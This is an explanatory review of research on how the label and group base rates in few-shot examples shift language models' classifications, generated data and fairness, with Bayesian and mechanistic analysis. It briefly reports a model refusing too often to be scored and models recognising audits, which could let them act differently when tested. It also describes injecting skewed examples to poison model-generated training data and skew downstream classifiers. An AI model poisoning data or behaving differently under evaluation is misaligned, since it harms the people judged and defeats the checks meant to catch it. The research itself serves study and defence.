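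With about 50 patients per group, a 10-point difference is five decisions, and a 30-point difference is about 16. A peer reviewer objected to the small test sets and to the use of only three runs. Xu and colleagues replied that they were measuring how answers change with the prompt, which depends less on the content of the images than accuracy does. They also reported that most of the differences were statistically significant, though at least one X-ray result was not. Their argument holds reasonably well for comparing two prompts on the same images, but it gives less reason to expect an effect of the same size in other patients.

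Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger on skin images because a model can apply a group's base rate only if it can tell who belongs to the group. All three models identified skin type accurately without any examples. They identified sex from X-rays better than chance but much less reliably, even with up to 50 examples. If this explanation is right, models that get better at recognising groups will also become more susceptible to the effect.

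Two tasks are weak evidence for this hypothesis, because they differ in many other ways, including difficulty and how common the disease is. GPT-4o also fits the hypothesis badly. It identified sex from X-rays better than the other models did, but its diagnoses responded less to the gap in the examples. Xu and colleagues think safety training may have made it less likely to use sex in medical judgments. The DecodingTrust results also show that recognizing a person's sex isn't enough, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not respond to a gap of 0.5 even though the census descriptions state each person's sex.

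### A gap that equal base rates did not prevent

Xu and colleagues expected examples from a mix of patients to reduce any bias the models already had. To test this, they fixed the malignancy rate in the examples at the true rate for both groups and added more and more examples.

Without examples, GPT-4o had almost no gap between the groups. With more examples, it began to call lesions malignant about 10 points more often in dark-skinned patients. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and the examples shrank it only modestly. On X-rays, neither model developed a gap between the sexes. Claude again refused too often to be included.

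More examples also changed the quality of GPT-4o's skin diagnoses, raising F1 for dark-skinned patients and lowering it for light-skinned ones. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both, so the mix of skin tones can't explain which group benefited. Xu and colleagues didn't identify the cause. With about 13 malignant lesions per group, one more detection raises the true positive rate by nearly eight percentage points, so a larger test set matters more for this result than for any of the others.

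The effect sizes in both DecodingTrust and this work should also be read with caution, because an artificial test set with equal base rates can change how fair a method looks. Li and colleagues compared prompt-based methods on test sets with equal proportions of groups and labels and on test sets with realistic proportions. Fairness scores were 36% to 138% better on the artificial sets.

### When the model writes new cases instead of deciding them

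Companies and hospitals with few records sometimes ask a language model to invent more, then train an ordinary classifier on the result. A skew in the examples can carry over into the invented records and then into the classifier. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) studied this with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model between 20 and 100 example rows, had it write two new rows at a time, and collected 5,000 rows per setting.

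Their model of the process treats the output as a mixture:

$$D_G \approx (1-\alpha_k)\,D_0 + \alpha_k\,\Phi(D_P)$$

Here *D_G* is the distribution of the generated rows, *D_0* is the distribution of the rows the model writes with no examples, and *D_P* is the distribution of the examples. Φ is any distortion the model introduces when it imitates the examples, and α_k, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to *k* examples. Suppose 30% of the women a model invents without examples are high earners, 70% of the women in the examples are, and Φ changes nothing. With α_k = 0.8, the share of high earners among the generated women would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, or 62%. If the share in the examples rose by 10 percentage points, the share in the output would rise by eight.

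Recasens and colleagues measured how far the examples and the output each moved from a reference distribution and fitted a straight line to the results, rather than estimating α_k itself. The slope rose with the number of examples in all four models. Adding examples makes the generated data more realistic when the examples are representative, and more skewed when they aren't.

To test whether models pick up a link between group and outcome, researchers raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at 50% among the men. The share of high earners among the women the models generated rose steadily, with Qwen-70B following the examples most closely. Among generated men, the share stayed near 50% in the larger models, but in Mistral-7B it also rose, though by less than among the women.

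The models also reproduced a pattern that appears only when sex and race are considered together. In the examples, the researchers made high incomes more common among Black women and white men than among white women and Black men, with equal numbers of all four groups. These differences largely cancel in a comparison of all men with all women, or of all Black people with all white people. Granite-8B reproduced the pattern more strongly when given more examples.

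Differences in how the models produce their output could partly explain why these models respond steadily to moderate skews while GPT-4 did not respond to a gap of 0.5. A model that writes new rows samples from its probabilities, so if the probability of "high income" rises from 0.50 to 0.62, about 12 more rows in every 100 carry that label. When a model decides cases, the same shift changes only the borderline decisions.

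#### The effect on classifiers trained on generated data

Recasens and colleagues then imagined a contributor who supplies some of the 80 examples. In the records of US criminal defendants, this person deliberately adds plausible cases of African-American defendants who reoffended. The researchers trained a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, on the generated rows and tested it on real defendants.

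| Model that wrote the data | Base-rate gap in generated data, no injected examples | With 60% injected | Classifier's demographic parity difference, no injected examples | With 60% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

A classifier trained on real records had a demographic parity difference of 0.13. The injected examples raised the difference well above that in every case, while the classifiers' F1 on real defendants changed by at most 0.03. Qwen-70B's data was badly skewed before any tampering, which suggests the skew came from the model's own training. Removing race from the classifier's inputs reduced the effect but left a small increase, presumably because other fields still carried some of the pattern. The skew also remained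 without the instruction to mirror the examples.

The Granite-8B figures are doubtful because Recasens and colleagues report both 0.12 and, in a separate comparison of classifiers, 0.52 for what appears to be the same random forest without injected examples. In that comparison, injecting examples lowered the random forest's difference from 0.52 to 0.41 but made three other types of classifier more skewed, by between 0.04 and 0.10.

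The results on other data are also mixed. On bank marketing records, the gap in the generated data grew clearly, but the classifier's gap grew only modestly with one model and hardly at all with the other. On diabetes records, the classifiers' gap between age groups shrank, falling from 0.37 to 0.19 with Qwen-70B, because the injected examples ran opposite to the existing gap. In most cases the examples moved the data in the intended direction, but whether that made the final decisions less equal depended on the initial gap and on how much the classifier relied on the group.

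### Tests on newer models

The 2026 research on hiring, lending and triage addresses the question less directly. DecodingTrust and Xu and colleagues varied the base-rate gap between protected groups in labelled examples, but none of the tests below does.

When only an applicant's name changes, several recent models show small gaps in their decisions, or none that researchers could detect. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés, and the only one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, much as human employers had in field experiments. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. These audits don't vary solved examples, so the same models might still follow a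 skewed set. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognise a transparent audit. Models might recognise an experiment just as easily if every man in its examples succeeds and every woman fails.

#### Triage with a hidden group

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, came closer to testing whether models learn from examples. Their prompt listed 80 simulated patients with risk scores, then two new patients, and the model had to choose which of the two to prioritise. In the main test, each patient was described by 12 numbers. Four of these, the proxies, tended to be higher in one of two groups, but the prompt never mentioned the groups. The researchers controlled how much the proxies contributed to the true risk.

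To measure the model's reliance on the proxies, they gave a patient the values the patient would have had in the other group and recorded how much more often the model chose that patient. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, to the same 80 examples.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression did not rely on them on average, but the language models did. Switching the proxies changed the chance of being chosen by 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly informative, which raised the regression's reliance on them from 0 to 23 points. For each point of that increase, the first three models' reliance changed by only 0.05 points on average. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28 points, with wide uncertainty.

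Most of these models' preference for one group can't have come from a link in the examples, because it was there when the examples contained no such link. Part of it came from how the proxy was written. When Wu and Xiao replaced each proxy with a label from "level 1" to "level 4", Qwen3.7-max had a reliance of 26.8 points, compared with 10.1 when they used arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reliance fell from 8.6 points to about zero. The models seem to have read a higher level as a greater need.

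The examples still had some influence. When the proxies had names related to neighbourhood and occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rely on them without examples. With 80 examples, its reliance rose to 18.6 points, although the proxies predicted nothing. In another test, Wu and Xiao gave the proxies neutral names and raised their correlation with risk in the examples from zero to 0.4. The model's reliance increased by 12.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the regression. So the model could respond to a link in the examples, but the size of its response depended little on the strength of the evidence.

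This is compatible with the GPT-4 result at a gap of 1.0. A rule such as "men earn more than $50,000, women don't" appears in words in every example. A weak relationship spread over several numbers is much harder to extract, so a model could plausibly learn the rule but get the weak relationship wrong.

#### Groups of different sizes

A model may also treat two groups differently when their base rates are equal but one group appears more often. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour of members of two invented animal communities. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. When asked to pick a teammate from one of them, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller community 12% of the time, compared with 46% for human participants. GPT-5.2's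 figure rose to 41% when both communities had the same number of deeds.

Mai and colleagues treat any systematic preference as an error, which is debatable because more evidence can be a reason to prefer the larger community. Someone who starts with no opinion (a uniform prior) and updates on the deeds would expect 67.9% good behaviour from the larger community and 66.7% from the smaller. When a model has to choose one, even this small difference can lead it to choose the larger community in a large majority of cases. This can't fully explain the preference, because GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time when that community's record was slightly better. On a similar task about two companies, GPT-5.2's preference for the larger one was weak enough to be due to chance.

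The statements weren't solved cases, and choosing between two groups isn't the same as deciding about a person. But the result matters for sets of examples like the loan data described earlier, in which men outnumber women. Even with equal approval rates within each sex, the model would have more evidence about men.

#### Past cases that resemble the new one

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested current models on refund and claim requests. Each prompt contained a written policy, three past cases with recorded decisions, and a new request that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. In one request, a customer wanted to return a game after an update removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek approved the refund in 0 of 6 attempts when the three past cases were marked as denied, and in 6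 of 6 when the same cases were marked as approved.

Across 65 such requests, switching the decisions in the three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Haiku 5.5 shifted by 30.9 points on a separate set of invented policies. These effects are large for recent models that were given the rules. However, the past cases were near-copies of the request, all three had the same label, and the requests were designed to be close calls.

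Strong facts in the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases included no decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower after strong cases than after weak ones, perhaps because the new request looked worse by comparison. A group's past successes could therefore help a new applicant through the recorded approvals but also hurt them by setting a higher standard.

The labels had a much larger effect when the past cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved DeepSeek's approvals by 9 points instead of 43. Yao and colleagues included no demographic groups, but their result suggests another way a gap between groups could arise. Suppose a lender's software retrieves the most similar past applications, and similarity partly reflects sex. The prompt for a woman's application would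 then contain mostly women's cases, and the prompt for a man's would contain mostly men's. If the women's cases include more denials, a model that follows the labels in its prompt would approve fewer women, even without learning a link between sex and outcome.

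## When is it right for a model to follow the base rate in its examples?

A model that leans towards the more common label in its prompt may be doing what a good statistician would do. A doctor should need stronger evidence to diagnose cancer in a clinic where few skin lesions are malignant than in one where half are. But the lean can be too strong or too weak, and it only makes sense if the examples indicate how common each label is among the new cases.

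### How a base rate should enter a decision

Write *M* for malignant, *B* for benign and *x* for what a photograph of a lesion shows. Bayes' rule gives p(M | x) = p(x | M) p(M) / p(x), and likewise for *B*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels p(x):

$$\frac{p(M \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid M)}{p(x \mid B)} \times \frac{p(M)}{p(B)}$$

The posterior odds on the left are the odds of malignancy once the doctor has seen the photograph. They equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio compares how often malignant and benign lesions look like this one, and the prior odds come from the base rate.

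In the skin-lesion test that Xu and colleagues used, about 25% of the lesions were malignant, so the prior odds of malignancy are 1 to 3. Suppose a lesion has features that are twice as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones. The posterior odds are then 2 to 3, which is a 40% probability of malignancy, so the decision is "benign". Now suppose the prompt contains equal numbers of malignant and benign examples, and the model takes its prior from them. The prior odds become 1 to 1, the probability of malignancy rises to 67%, and the decision changes to "malignant". Of every 100 lesions that look like this one, 40 are malignant, so the new answer is wrong 60 times instead of 40.

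The two factors add on a logarithmic scale, so changing the prior adds log 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds of every lesion. This shift changes the decision for every lesion whose true probability of malignancy is between 25% and 50%.

A clinic might want that, because missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole. If a missed cancer is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to act on any probability above 25%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a general rule for changing the share of negative training examples to suit how bad each error is. But it also argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers produced by some standard learning methods. It is simpler to keep the probability accurate and lower the threshold for acting on it.

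### How far eight examples should move a learner

So far the true rate was known. Usually a learner has to estimate it, combining the examples with what it already expected. The standard tool is the Beta-Bernoulli model. The learner starts with a Beta distribution over the unknown base rate θ, with density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1−θ)^(β−1). If *k* of *n* examples are positive, their likelihood is θ^k(1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with α + k and β + n − k in place of α and β, and its mean is the new estimate:

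$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

The prior therefore works like a memory of α positive and β negative cases. Suppose six of eight examples are malignant. A learner with a flat prior (α = β = 1), which considers all base rates equally plausible, estimates 7/10 = 0.70. If the learner's earlier experience is worth 20 cases at 25%, then α = 5 and β = 15, and the estimate is 11/28 = 0.39. For the lesion with evidence of 2 to 1, the results are:

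| Where the prior comes from | Base rate used | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Balanced examples, taken at face value | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Six of eight malignant, flat prior | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Six of eight malignant, prior worth 20 cases | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Even the learner with 20 earlier cases changes its decision after eight lopsided examples, so a changed decision is weak evidence that a model has reasoned badly. A change caused by the order of the examples is stronger evidence, because the formula does not include order. If the base rate is stable, a rational learner has no reason to give the last example extra weight.

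### Correcting for a known change of base rate

Someone who knows the base rate in the examples and the one in the target population can adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, treated this problem for ordinary classifiers. Multiply each label's probability by its target rate *q(y)* over its rate in the prompt *p(y)*, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

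$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \dfrac{q(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y' \mid x)}$$

With balanced examples, the model gave the lesion a 67% probability of malignancy. To adjust for a base rate of 25%, we multiply this by 0.25/0.50, which gives 0.33, and multiply the 33% for "benign" by 0.75/0.50, which gives 0.50. After rescaling, the probability of malignancy is 0.33/0.83 = 0.40, which is correct for that base rate.

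This works only if the model has fully adopted the prompt's base rate. The learner with 20 earlier cases saw 75% malignant examples but used a rate of 39%. If someone corrects its answer of 56% as though it had used 75%, the result is 13%, far below the correct 40%. In general, the corrected log-odds are off by the same amount for every case:

$$\text{error} = \log\frac{p_{\text{used}}}{1-p_{\text{used}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{prompt}}}{1-p_{\text{prompt}}}$$

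For a model that overreacts to the prompt's rate, the correction is too small instead of too large.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) shows this mismatch in GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, when it classified film reviews. To estimate the share of positive reviews implied by the model's predictions, the researchers had it write 100 new reviews in the style of the examples and averaged the label probabilities it gave them. With four examples in the prompt, the implied share was above 50% for every mix except four negatives. If one of the four examples is positive and half of the real reviews are positive, the naive correction doubles the weight on "positive", although the model already leans that way.

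On average, GPT-2 XL still scored a positive review higher than a negative one more than 95% of the time, but its F1 barely reached 0.8. Most of the error therefore came from the base rate, which a correction can fix if it divides by the rate the model actually uses.

The formula also requires that malignant lesions look the same in both populations, that benign lesions do too, and that only their proportions differ. The model's probabilities must also be accurate before the adjustment, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) notes that those of modern neural networks are not. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) points out that adjusting the base rates can leave persistent mistakes when there are many classes. Finally, someone has to know the target rate. In the generative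 calibration study, existing methods gave such unstable estimates of it that accuracy fell below that of uncorrected prompting.

### Do models update like a rational learner?

Coin flips are a good test because the Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 12 billion parameters. Every model favoured heads when asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% regardless of the stated chance of heads, and instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when that chance was 0% or 100%.

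Showing the models past flips worked much better. Three flips improved the estimates a good deal, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's actual odds. Gupta, Corona and colleagues concluded that the models started from poor priors but updated in a broadly Bayesian way.

This conclusion needs a qualification, because the best fit was a Bayesian learner that forgets. The researchers used a sequence in which the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. Before adding each new flip, their fitted learner multiplies its old counts by a factor γ:

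$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}]$$

The brackets equal 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other. When γ = 1, this is the ordinary rule. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. In a long sequence, the latest flip gets 1 − γ of the total weight, which is 12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 53% for its instruction-tuned version. Forgetting earlier flips is sensible if the coin may change. With loan examples from a stable population, forgetting would be a mistake and would look just like recency bias.

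In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each of 100 flips, they compared the model's probability of heads with the flat-prior estimate, (1 + heads)/(2 + flips). The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 1, even though the most uneven coins landed heads 25% or 75% of the time. The smallest models also gave visibly different estimates depending on whether the flips arrived one per turn or all in one prompt.

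The question may have caused some of the overshoot, because the model had to predict the next flip. If 75% of flips are heads, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model that estimated 75% correctly could still put nearly all its probability on heads. Few-shot classification has the same ambiguity, because the model has to give a label rather than a probability.

### Base rates stated in words

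The coin-flip results suggest that models learn a base rate better from examples than from a sentence stating it. Results from other tasks and newer models are more complicated.

People often give base rates too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* describes a suspected wrist fracture with a prior probability of 5%. The scan detects 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of patients without one, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.25 = 3.4 and raises the probability only to about 15%. Many surgeons in the study neglected the base rate to some degree. In 2023, language models were inconsistent on such problems. According to *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 once solved a well-known mammogram problem with Bayes' theorem,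 but both also answered 10% where the correct answer was 7.7%.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how much weight models give to a stated rate in a task where they also had to judge evidence. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock told them that about 20% or about 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal observer who trusts this figure should shift the log-odds of every text by

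$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. If the evidence in a text is evenly balanced, changing the stated rate from 20% to 80% moves the ideal observer's probability from 20% to 80%. A shift 3.9 times as large could move the probability for the same text from 0.4% to 99.6%, so the stated rate would almost entirely determine the answer.

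The size of the shift also depended on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so part of the increase reflects scale rather than a specific sensitivity to base rates. Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point, not a standard that every sensible judge must meet, because a stated rate may deserve less weight if conditions are changing.

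The closest comparison of stated and shown rates on larger models is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), in which 20 models chose between pairs of gambles. The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made much the same choices in both formats, usually close to those that maximise expected payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed their choices considerably when they saw only past outcomes, and those choices were further from maximising expected payoff.

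Some change is legitimate, because 20 outcomes won't match the stated probabilities exactly. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of gambles and included no classification task. But the two kinds of model differed greatly, and among the open models, training for mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference. The finding that shown rates work better than stated ones may therefore apply mainly to small or older models.

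### Random samples and teaching examples

The Beta-Bernoulli calculation treats every example as a random draw from the population that the model will judge, but many prompts don't contain such a sample. Someone explaining a task may pick one clear case of each label, or a few instructive borderline cases. Case-control studies in medicine are similar, and Saerens and colleagues give them as an example of data with an unrepresentative label mix. If a researcher recruits 100 patients with a disease and 100 people without it, the even split reflects the design of the study and doesn't show how common the disease is in the population.

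Suppose someone chose six malignant and two benign examples purely to teach the task. They would have chosen the same mix whatever the real base rate, so the mix is no evidence about it. The learner with 20 earlier cases should keep its estimate at 25% and give the lesion a 40% probability of malignancy. If it knows that the examples are a random sample, it should raise that probability to 56%. If, after seeing the examples, it thinks they are equally likely to have been chosen for teaching or sampled at random, its estimate of the base rate is the average of 25% and 39%, or 32%, and the probability of malignancy is 49%. The same prompt can justify either decision, depending on how the examples were picked.

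The label mix can indicate whether the examples were sampled at random. At a true rate of 25%, eight random cases include exactly four malignant ones only about 9% of the time, and six or more about 0.4% of the time. A learner with good background knowledge should treat an even split as probably deliberate and mostly ignore its base rate.

Balanced examples can still teach the task. In Laubrock's experiments, about 80% of the short chat messages came from an AI, but the solved examples were half human and half AI. With 16 examples in the prompt, the models' scores separated the two kinds of message better in 8 of 11 conditions. This separation doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between the two labels, so it can improve even when the examples have the wrong base rate.

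A user could simply tell the model where the cases come from. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from a radiology quiz. With no context, the right diagnosis was among the model's top three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that quiz cases favour rare diseases, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt falsely presented them as primary care cases. When only the first diagnosis counted, the gain was not statistically significant. The primary care prompt also changed the model's role to that of an experienced primary care physician, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the model used information about the source of the cases, and false information lowered its accuracy.

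It is less clear that models make such allowances unprompted. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models generally take samples at face value and overlook how the sampling process shaped them. For example, people who don't know the answer to a question online usually don't reply, so the written replies make ignorance look rarer than it is. The paper does not test this weakness with solved examples. None of the experiments described here gave a model the same uneven examples twice, presented once as a random sample and once as teaching material. A rational learner should follow the label mix much more closely in the first case.

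#### Content that should make no difference

Without that comparison, a shift towards the more common label could be sensible inference or just a reaction to whatever is in the prompt. Models do react to material that should not affect their answer. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) placed short passages before a task without asking the model to use them. In one experiment, eight models chose between a more cautious and a less cautious action in everyday organisational decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action 50% of the time with no passage and under 1% of the time after passages describing failures elsewhere. For Claude Opus 4.7, accounts of failures lowered this rate by 40 percentage points and accounts of success raised it by 42.

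Whether these shifts are errors is debatable, since reports of defects or delays elsewhere can be a reason for care. Errors are clearer in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which five open models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each task had one correct answer. The researchers added reviews of things outside the requirements, such as packaging. Reviews that praised the wrong product raised its probability by 19 points, and critical reviews raised it by 17. Mentioning the product seems to have mattered far more than what the review said about it.

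Reasoning and warnings gave limited protection. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode increased the effects of the passages. Asking the open models to be critical of the material reduced the effect of the failure accounts by about 37% but slightly increased the effect of the favourable ones.

The passages were not solved cases, so the size of these effects doesn't apply to label mixes. But if criticism of a product can make a model more likely to choose it, seeing the word "deny" many times might make a model more likely to answer "deny" for reasons unrelated to how common denials are.

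### Should examples match real base rates?

A model should match the base rate in its examples when the labels are accurate and the examples come from the population it will serve, because a prior taken from the wrong base rate causes avoidable errors, as with the lesion. Xu and colleagues recommend matching for medical prompts, within each group as well as overall.

The argument for following the base rate is weaker when the labels record past decisions. Suppose men and women repay loans equally often, but loan officers used to approve 60% of men and 30% of women. A man and a woman now submit applications whose contents favour approval by 2 to 1. If the model uses each group's approval rate from the old records, the man's odds of approval are 1.5 × 2 = 3, a 75% chance. The woman's are (3/7) × 2 = 6/7, a 46% chance, so the model refuses her. The arithmetic is correct, but the result predicts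 the old officers' decision rather than whether she will repay.

Recording repayment instead of approval partly solves this problem, but a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If officers approved only the strongest female applicants, the women with repayment records are not a random sample of the women who applied.

Even accurate group rates can mislead a model that uses them on top of other information. Suppose women in some population default more often only because they earn less, and the application states each person's income. Among people with the same income, men and women then repay equally often. Writing *g* for the group,

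$$p(y \mid x, g) = p(y \mid x)$$

and the correct adjustment for sex is zero. A model that adds the women's lower repayment rate to what it has already inferred from their income counts the same disadvantage twice. In this situation, accuracy itself gives no reason to use the group's base rate.

When group membership predicts the outcome even after the model has accounted for everything else in the application, using the group rate reduces errors on average. But two people with otherwise identical applications can then get different decisions because of their sex or race, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether that is acceptable.

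Language models' behaviour reflects this conflict. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. After learning that one of the two had performed surgery, the models estimated who was the doctor, and their answers were close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own stated assumptions. But they condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and did so more harshly than human participants did.

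The first half of this result is weak evidence that the models used gender base rates well. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the person who operated must be the doctor whatever the prior. But Vitali and Banaji's second finding is a reason not to rely on a model to decide when group base rates are appropriate, because a model's judgement about using them can contradict its own use of them.

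People who write prompts can choose the overall rate and the group rates in their examples separately. If 45% of applicants should get loans, the examples can show approvals for 45% of the men and 45% of the women. This conveys how common approvals are without suggesting that they depend on sex.

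## What happens inside the model when the examples are uneven?

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it is using base rates sensibly or just copying a frequent word, so researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. Because this requires access to the weights, the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Some studies only record which internal activity accompanies a biased answer, so their evidence is correlational. Others change part of the computation and check whether the answer changes, which gives much better evidence of a cause.

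### How attention passes labels forward

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Its layers update these vectors in turn. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, of which each layer has several. A head computes a query vector *q* for the current token, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token gets, and the head passes on the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling constant,

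$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, used this to explain both majority label bias and recency bias. They studied Llama-7B and GPT-J on five text classification tasks and replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn from the examples what each label meant. They then set individual attention heads to zero. In each model, 12 heads out of several hundred mattered most, six for each label. Zeroing Llama's six "foo" heads cut accuracy from 86% to almost zero when the right answer was "foo", and raised it from 89% to 99% when the right answer was "bar".

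Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads work as follows:

1. In the early layers, each label's token in the prompt gathers information about the case it belongs to.
2. The last token of the prompt gathers information about the new case.
3. In the later layers, the heads compare the last token's query with the key at each label.
4. They pass the labels forward in proportion to how well the cases match.

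For example, suppose a new loan applicant matches approved applicants twice as well as denied ones, so that e^(q·k) is 2 for an approved example and 1 for a denied one. If the head attends only to the labels, the weights are:

| Examples | Attention to each approval | Attention to each denial | Total for "approve" | Total for "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 approved, 2 denied | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
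| 1 approved, 3 denied | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the approved example still gets more attention than any other, but the three denials together outweigh it. Writing *n* for the number of examples with a label and *m* for their average match,

$$\frac{\text{total for approve}}{\text{total for deny}} = \frac{n_{\text{approve}}}{n_{\text{deny}}} \times \frac{m_{\text{approve}}}{m_{\text{deny}}}$$

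This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the ratio of counts in place of the prior odds. An attention head that only copies labels could therefore behave much like a learner that takes its prior from the prompt. Even if the account is right, it doesn't establish whether the model's bias comes from inference or copying.

### Testing the account of majority label bias

Yu and Ananiadou first removed one of the two "foo" examples from each prompt. As they expected, total attention to "foo" fell in the "foo" heads, and total attention to "bar" rose in the "bar" heads. But this result was almost guaranteed, because attention shares add up to one. If the other match scores stay the same, removing an example must lower the total for its label and raise the totals for everything else.

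Their intervention is more informative. They started with prompts that had two to four examples of each label, then removed one example of either label. To compensate, they took the information that the 12 heads had drawn from the rarer label's positions, multiplied it by

$$a = 0.03 \times \frac{\text{examples of the commoner label}}{\text{examples of the rarer label}}$$

and added it to the model's final vector. They measured how far accuracy moved from its balanced level, adding together the changes for the two kinds of removal. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the total fell from 23 percentage points to 17. The average reduction was 29.1% for Llama and 14.9% for GPT-J, although for GPT-J on financial news the change grew from 4 points to 6.

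So most of the effect remained. The partial success doesn't confirm the explanation either, because extra weight on the rarer label would offset a bias towards the more common one, whatever caused that bias. A better test would compare this boost with an equal one from randomly chosen heads.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* has stronger evidence for the basic division between keys and values. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied internal activations from one to the other. When the difference was that the two labels were swapped, the values at the label tokens in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When the difference was that one example's sentence came from the other class, the keys carried the effect.

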